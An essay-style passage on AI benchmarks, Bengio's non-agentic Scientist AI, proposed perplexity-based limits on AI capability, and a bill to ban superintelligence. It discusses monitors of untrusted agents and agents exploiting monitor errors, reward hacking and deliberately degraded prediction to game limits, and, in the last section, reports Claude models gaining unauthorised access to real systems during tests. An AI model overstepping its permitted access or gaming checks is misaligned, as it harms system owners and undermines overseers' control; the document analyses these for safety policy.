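OpenAI also built a benchmark that fits its definition of AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total earnings among those that people do mainly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, along with the documents, spreadsheets or other files that a good answer would contain.

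In one task, which Artificial Analysis reproduces on its website, a model has to produce a diagram of a band's equipment on stage, as a finished file that a sound engineer could use. The diagram has to show each musician's microphone and monitor speaker, list the inputs and outputs at the top, and number the speakers counterclockwise from stage right.

Another expert in the same occupation then compares the model's file with the professional's, without being told which is which, and decides whether one is better. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. If a model wins three comparisons out of nine, ties one and loses five, it has won 33% and won or tied 44%. OpenAI usually reports wins and ties together, while the research group Epoch AI shows only wins by default.

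The difference matters because a model can win or tie more than half the time without being better than the professionals. If two equally good experts tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40%, and so would win or tie 60%.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test on 220 of the tasks, winning or tying 47.6%. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December. In 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even allowing for ties, graders clearly preferred the best models' files to the professionals' more than half the time.

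The 84.9% figure doesn't mean a model could do that share of anybody's job, because GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start, whereas a real employee often has to work out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less background, the model they tested did worse. GDPval also leaves out tasks that require talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. The tasks are typically shorter than their average of seven hours suggests. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks, so a few long ones must raise the average.

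GDPval favours agents over systems that only answer in text. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to check its work carefully, for instance by turning its documents into images and looking at them. The share of runs in which it inspected its files this way rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. But the scoring does not reward a persona. Graders were not supposed to know which files came from a machine, so Grok's occasional references to itself by name were a minor problem for the test.

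METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses people's work differently. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involved programming. Picking out a certain type of file from four names took a few seconds, while rewriting a financial program to run much faster took about eight hours. They then gave the same tasks to models and looked at how success fell as the human time increased. They fitted this curve to each model's results:

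P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

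The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not the model, which may need only a few minutes. It also requires only a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from a programmer.

In March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, but the true figure could have been from 6 to 98 hours. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR had too few hard ones left to measure it precisely.

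### Testing people and machines together

GDPval's main score and METR's time horizon both measure how well a machine works alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such tests push developers towards replacing people because the tests neglect what makes a good partner. Most benchmarks give a model little or no credit for asking a sensible question, admitting uncertainty or teaching its user something, and tend to reward a confident answer instead.

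The study they cite by Bansal and colleagues, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), shows why solo accuracy can mislead. It considers a person who can either accept a program's recommendation or solve the problem without it. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time, and two programs each make recommendations on 100 cases:

- **Program A** is right in 85 cases, but nothing indicates which 15 are wrong. The person can accept everything and get 85 right, or ignore the program and get about 90.
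- **Program B** is right in only 80 cases, but it marks 40 as uncertain and is always right about the other 60. The person accepts those 60 and solves the other 40, getting about 36 of them right. The team gets 96.

A solo benchmark would rank A first, although B is more useful. Bansal and colleagues also found on real data sets that the most accurate program wasn't always the best teammate. But they calculated the team's results from assumptions about how a person would behave, so the study shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is among people using chat assistants.

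How people use a model also matters. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan in which people used language models for creative work. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when they did their own writing and asked the model for feedback. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse because its draft anchored their ideas. A score for the model alone could not have predicted both results.

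Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. **The model alone.** Developers would keep using ordinary benchmarks to check basic abilities, since these are quick and cheap.
2. **The model with a simulated person.** Another AI system would play the human partner, so that developers could try out many designs.
3. **The model with real people.** Developers would save this slow and expensive test mainly for systems they were about to release.

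They also outline a first benchmark. Programmers would fix real bugs in public software alone, alongside an AI in real time, or by exchanging work with it. In a fourth group, AI would work alone. Researchers would count the bugs fixed and the time taken, record whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and test whether they had become better at programming when working without it.

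The most obvious objection is the cost. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share the equipment and recruitment, and that huge numbers of people have already compared models on Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's visitors usually judge a single reply, which takes much less effort than working with a model for a day. The simulated partners would save more money, though Kulveit and colleagues accept that the simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety. Simulated partners would also have to be humanlike to be useful, so the programme would give researchers a new reason to build machines that imitate people, even though it is meant to end the contest between people and machines.

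A different objection is that a driverless taxi has to be safe without help, so it would make no sense to score it only as part of a team. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and don't want to abandon solo tests. They point out that even a driverless taxi shares the road with human drivers and has people monitoring it remotely, so its developers also need to test how well it works with them. This is sensible, but it means they accept that the right test depends on the job, and a benchmark for teams won't change whether a customer wants a car with no driver.

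### Whether benchmarks led or followed

Kulveit and colleagues claim more broadly that benchmarks steer what developers build. In support, they cite a paper describing the ImageNet contest. That contest helped persuade researchers to adopt deep learning, but it gave companies no reason to build agents instead of tools.

OpenAI made autonomous systems a goal in its 2018 charter, before any of the tests of agents described here existed. In spring 2023, hobbyists were already running GPT-4 in a loop with a program called Auto-GPT, which let it set its own subtasks and search the web. METR's time horizon and GDPval both appeared in 2025, after companies had begun to sell agents, so neither can have started the trend toward agents.

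SWE-bench is a better candidate. Jimenez and colleagues released it in October 2023 to test whether models could fix real software bugs, and the best model at the time fixed about 2%. In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced a programming agent, Devin, and advertised that it could fix nearly 14%. Other companies soon competed on the same test. SWE-bench probably helped focus developers on programming agents, but businesses already paid programmers to do the tasks it tested, so developers would have had a commercial reason to build such agents anyway.

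Some benchmark designers now choose tasks for their market value. GDPval selected occupations by their total wages. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) cover only fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, so the benchmark could still influence what developers do next, even though expected sales guided its design.

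Newsroom America summarises OpenAI research from December 2026 that links gains on benchmarks with faster growth in business use. That link can't show whether developers trained models to score well and then found customers for them, or made models more useful to customers and raised their scores as a result.

Better evidence comes from a few cases where raising benchmark scores and serving customers called for different choices. Specialised systems beat ChatGPT on SuperGLUE, but developers went on building chat assistants. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on customers' requests when the public benchmarks favoured other tasks. In both cases, developers chose to serve customers. OpenAI has also introduced *LifeVal*, a benchmark of everyday help with tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. Records of what companies decided to train their agents on, and why, would be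 better evidence still, but companies rarely publish them.

Commercial demand is therefore the better explanation for the turn to agents, though benchmarks helped determine which kinds of work came first. Employers will still compare agents with employees, whether or not benchmarks include that comparison, because they already know what they pay for a task and how well their staff do it.

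## Proposals for AI without agency and for limits set by human ability, 2025–2026

Companies had good commercial reasons to build agents, but by 2025 some safety researchers doubted that anyone should build very capable ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, wanted researchers to stop modeling AI on people. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed keeping the comparison with people and using it to set limits on AI.

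### Bengio's change of mind

In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit for safety research. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that AI research, "especially my own research", had long taken human intelligence, including its capacity for agency, as a model. He asked whether it was still wise to imitate people, with their biases, moral weaknesses and potential for deception, as machines approached or passed human ability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that researchers who pursue human-level performance naturally build in agency along with intelligence, because people have both.

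Bengio is one of the few leading researchers to have said so plainly that the human model led to agents. However, he was looking back and arguing for an alternative, and some of his best-known work, on language modelling and machine translation, produced tools rather than agents. He also attributes the rapid growth in agents' abilities partly to "the commercial value of automating numerous human tasks" in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, the abstract of a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference. His testimony is therefore evidence that the human model had some influence, but not that it mattered more than commercial demand.

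### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and his colleagues call their alternative Scientist AI. It would try to explain what it observes, without imitating or trying to please people. Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Ideally, it would weigh every theory by how probable the data make it:

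P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and somebody asks whether this would do harm. There is a 90% chance that the folder contains only temporary files, in which case deleting it has a 1% chance of doing harm. There is a 10% chance that it contains the only copy of a company's accounts, which raises the chance of harm to 95%:

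P(harm) = (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.95) = 0.009 + 0.095 ≈ 10%

A system that considered only the more likely theory would put the risk at 1%. No computer could go through every possible theory, so the researchers plan to train a neural network to approximate the answer.

Several features are meant to keep the system free of goals:

- **No feedback from the world during training.** The system learns from data that it can't affect. If training rewarded accurate predictions about events after its release, it could score better by influencing those events, or by persuading engineers to give it more computing power.
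- **A single best solution.** The training has only one ideal result, which is the correct set of probabilities. A system with an agenda of its own would have to give some wrong probabilities, and so would score worse.
- **Predictions about a world without the system.** A forecast of an election can change how people vote. Users can instead ask what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no effect on the world.
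- **No memory between questions.** The system can't carry a plan over from one answer to the next.

### Could it become an agent by accident?

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that accidental agency is very unlikely, using the game of Go. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player has to find such a move 100 times in a row. Someone playing at random would succeed with a probability of:

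0.01^100 = 10^(−200)

That is about as likely as getting heads on 664 coin tosses in a row. Bengio measures agency by this number of tosses, or bits. A predictor that could gain power over people despite their resistance would also need to give a long series of well-chosen answers. Such predictors would be a tiny fraction of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by chance.

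But training does not pick a predictor at random. DeepMind's AlphaGo found winning moves in Go because its training rewarded winning. Bengio agrees that what the training optimises is crucial, so he rules out feedback from the world. The calculation is a good reason to think that dangerous agency won't arise by chance, but training might still encourage it if the details are wrong.

### Text full of agents

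Human writing is one possible source of agency in AI. GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text, and according to the persona selection model, chat assistants are characters that models learned in much the same way. Scientist AI would learn from the same kinds of text.

Bengio proposes labeling the training data differently. A proven theorem would appear as "X is true", but a tweet, or even a claim in a scientific paper, would appear as "someone wrote X". If a company's brochure described a drug as safe, the system would learn that someone wrote this and consider possible reasons, such as that the drug is safe or that the company wants to sell it. A user could then ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what a person would be likely to write about it.

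This gives the system a way to learn about liars without speaking as one. It has some weaknesses, most of which Bengio acknowledges:

- **Few facts are certain enough to label as true.** The system would have to learn to judge truth partly from its own explanations of why people write things.
- **Its statements might drift in meaning.** If "harmless" gradually came to mean something else inside the system, an honest answer could still mislead people. Bengio thinks this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and suggests testing for it by comparison with ordinary language models.
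- **It might withhold what it knows.** The "ELK" in the talk's title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Bengio claims to have solved only part of this. The system might answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but people could trust it when it was confident.

Even that guarantee holds only as data and computing power grow without bound. A real system would be an approximation, and nobody yet knows how much computing power it would need to be reliable enough.

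### Turning the predictor into an agent

Someone could also deliberately turn Scientist AI into an agent, as developers did with language models by adding scaffolding. A simple program with no intelligence of its own could query Scientist AI to find which of twenty actions was most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat the process.

Bengio and colleagues accept this and say people would have to prevent it through technical safeguards, security around the system, and laws. Their design therefore addresses the danger that an AI will acquire goals nobody gave it. It offers much less protection against a person who gives it a bad goal, and Karnofsky's tools had the same limitation.

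One practical advantage of LawZero's proposal over Karnofsky's is that customers don't have to give up agents. In the 2026 talk, Bengio suggests using Scientist AI as a monitor that rejects potentially dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted agents. In the folder example, the monitor would block the deletion if the acceptable risk were 1%. It could also treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse, so an incomplete answer to the ELK problem might be enough.

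A monitor still takes time and computing power, and one that rejects actions whenever it is unsure could make an agent useless for some jobs. The agent might also find actions that the monitor misjudges. Bengio says developers will need to design agents that don't exploit such errors, and that society should decide what counts as harm, preferably by democratic means.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

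OpenAI's 2018 charter made outperforming people the company's goal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

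Altman and Brockman proposed that the limits should change over time and that a laboratory should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

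*Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow. The second condition could undermine the limits, because people can do more with AI than without it. If what people can do with AI counts as human ability, every better model would justify a higher limit. Comparing AI with human ability makes sense only if the comparison specifies what help the people have.

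### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which it called the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Google had used it for Meena. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict an enormous body of data, so tracking how well models predict should reveal more about progress than tracking the techniques.

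Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99 on private computer code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems when their loss on this code fell to about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 and e^0.76 ≈ 2.1.

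Neither number measures how the models compare with people. People are much worse than language models at guessing the next piece of a text, so a limit set at human perplexity would forbid models that companies have sold for years. OpenAI's proposal takes human ability into account differently, since its first threshold is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That comparison is more useful than most human baselines, because people would need this ability to stay in control.

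### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes Pachocki's data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that it would make a poor limit by itself. Loss measures a model after pre-training and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

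| | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

If laboratories had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training to make laboratories do more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, which it can learn to get by cheating. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Kaplan prefers a broader set of checks, including outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

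Pachocki had anticipated part of this. He proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four problems that he raised himself:

1. Perplexity is difficult to compare across laboratories.
2. It isn't closely connected to tests that would tell anyone what to do.
3. It misses advances outside pre-training.
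4. Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing AI down. They add that laboratories could game it. A very capable model could manage without the letter "Z", for example, yet it would be terrible at predicting text that contained one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1/2 to 99 out of 100 pieces of text, but only 10^(−30) to the last, which contains a "Z":

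perplexity = (2^99 × 10^30)^(1/100) ≈ 4

Without that one failure, its perplexity would be 2. A laboratory under this limit would have a reason to make its model predict badly, much as Turing's machine had to get sums wrong to seem human.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity might slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result would hold for those models, especially if laboratories put all their effort into other kinds of training.

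OpenAI's history suggests that the effect could be even smaller. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. It would have had much more effect in 2026, when pre-training began to improve quickly again.

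### A ban on matching people

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter limit in September 2026. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal:

- **Human ability.** The system can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different kinds of work, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
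- **Danger.** The system is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill's first definition as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, but the word "match" makes it much broader. Altman and Brockman would let AI exceed people by a controlled amount, whereas the bill would forbid AI that only equals them. A company that achieved the goal in OpenAI's charter would very probably violate it. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, though Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance of passing the current Congress.

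The first definition also doesn't specify which people count. A prosecutor could point to GDPval, where graders often preferred the best models' work to that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The defence could answer that GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in *A Definition of AGI*. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, even by its sponsors' account. Supporters of a ban may accept that, but the ban would then cover existing products as well as superintelligence in the usual sense.

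The first definition also does not distinguish tools from agents. A Scientist AI that answered questions better than human experts in most fields could be illegal, even if it had no goals and never acted. The second definition is closer to what safety researchers fear, and it could apply to a system with a narrow range of very dangerous skills. It is harder to enforce, because nobody can safely test whether a system can disempower humanity. Regulators would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown.

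### A bad character or a reckless agent?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that their instructions described as simulations. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

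"Reckless agent" describes these cases better than "malicious character", since a malicious character would probably have had some aim besides the assigned task or tried to hide what it was doing. Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong goal also fits better, and it didn't depend on the machine having a character.

Character may still be part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two alignment problems in the incidents the company had found by August: a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and "motivated reasoning", a psychological term for believing what suits one's purposes. A careless contractor who assumed everything was an exercise might have behaved the same way. If character is part of the explanation, developers should train the Assistant to be more conscientious, as well as change how they reward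 it for finishing tasks.

Neither picture explains the whole problem. Anthropic also blamed an operational security failure, a configuration error that had connected the models to the internet. And it was judging its own models, although it planned an independent review with METR.

A monitor like Bengio's might have helped whichever picture is right. It would have had no task to finish, so nothing would have biased it towards the theory that the systems were simulated. Even a modest probability that they were real could have led it to block the action, as with the folder of accounts. A limit on the perplexity of future models would have made no difference, because the models involved already existed.
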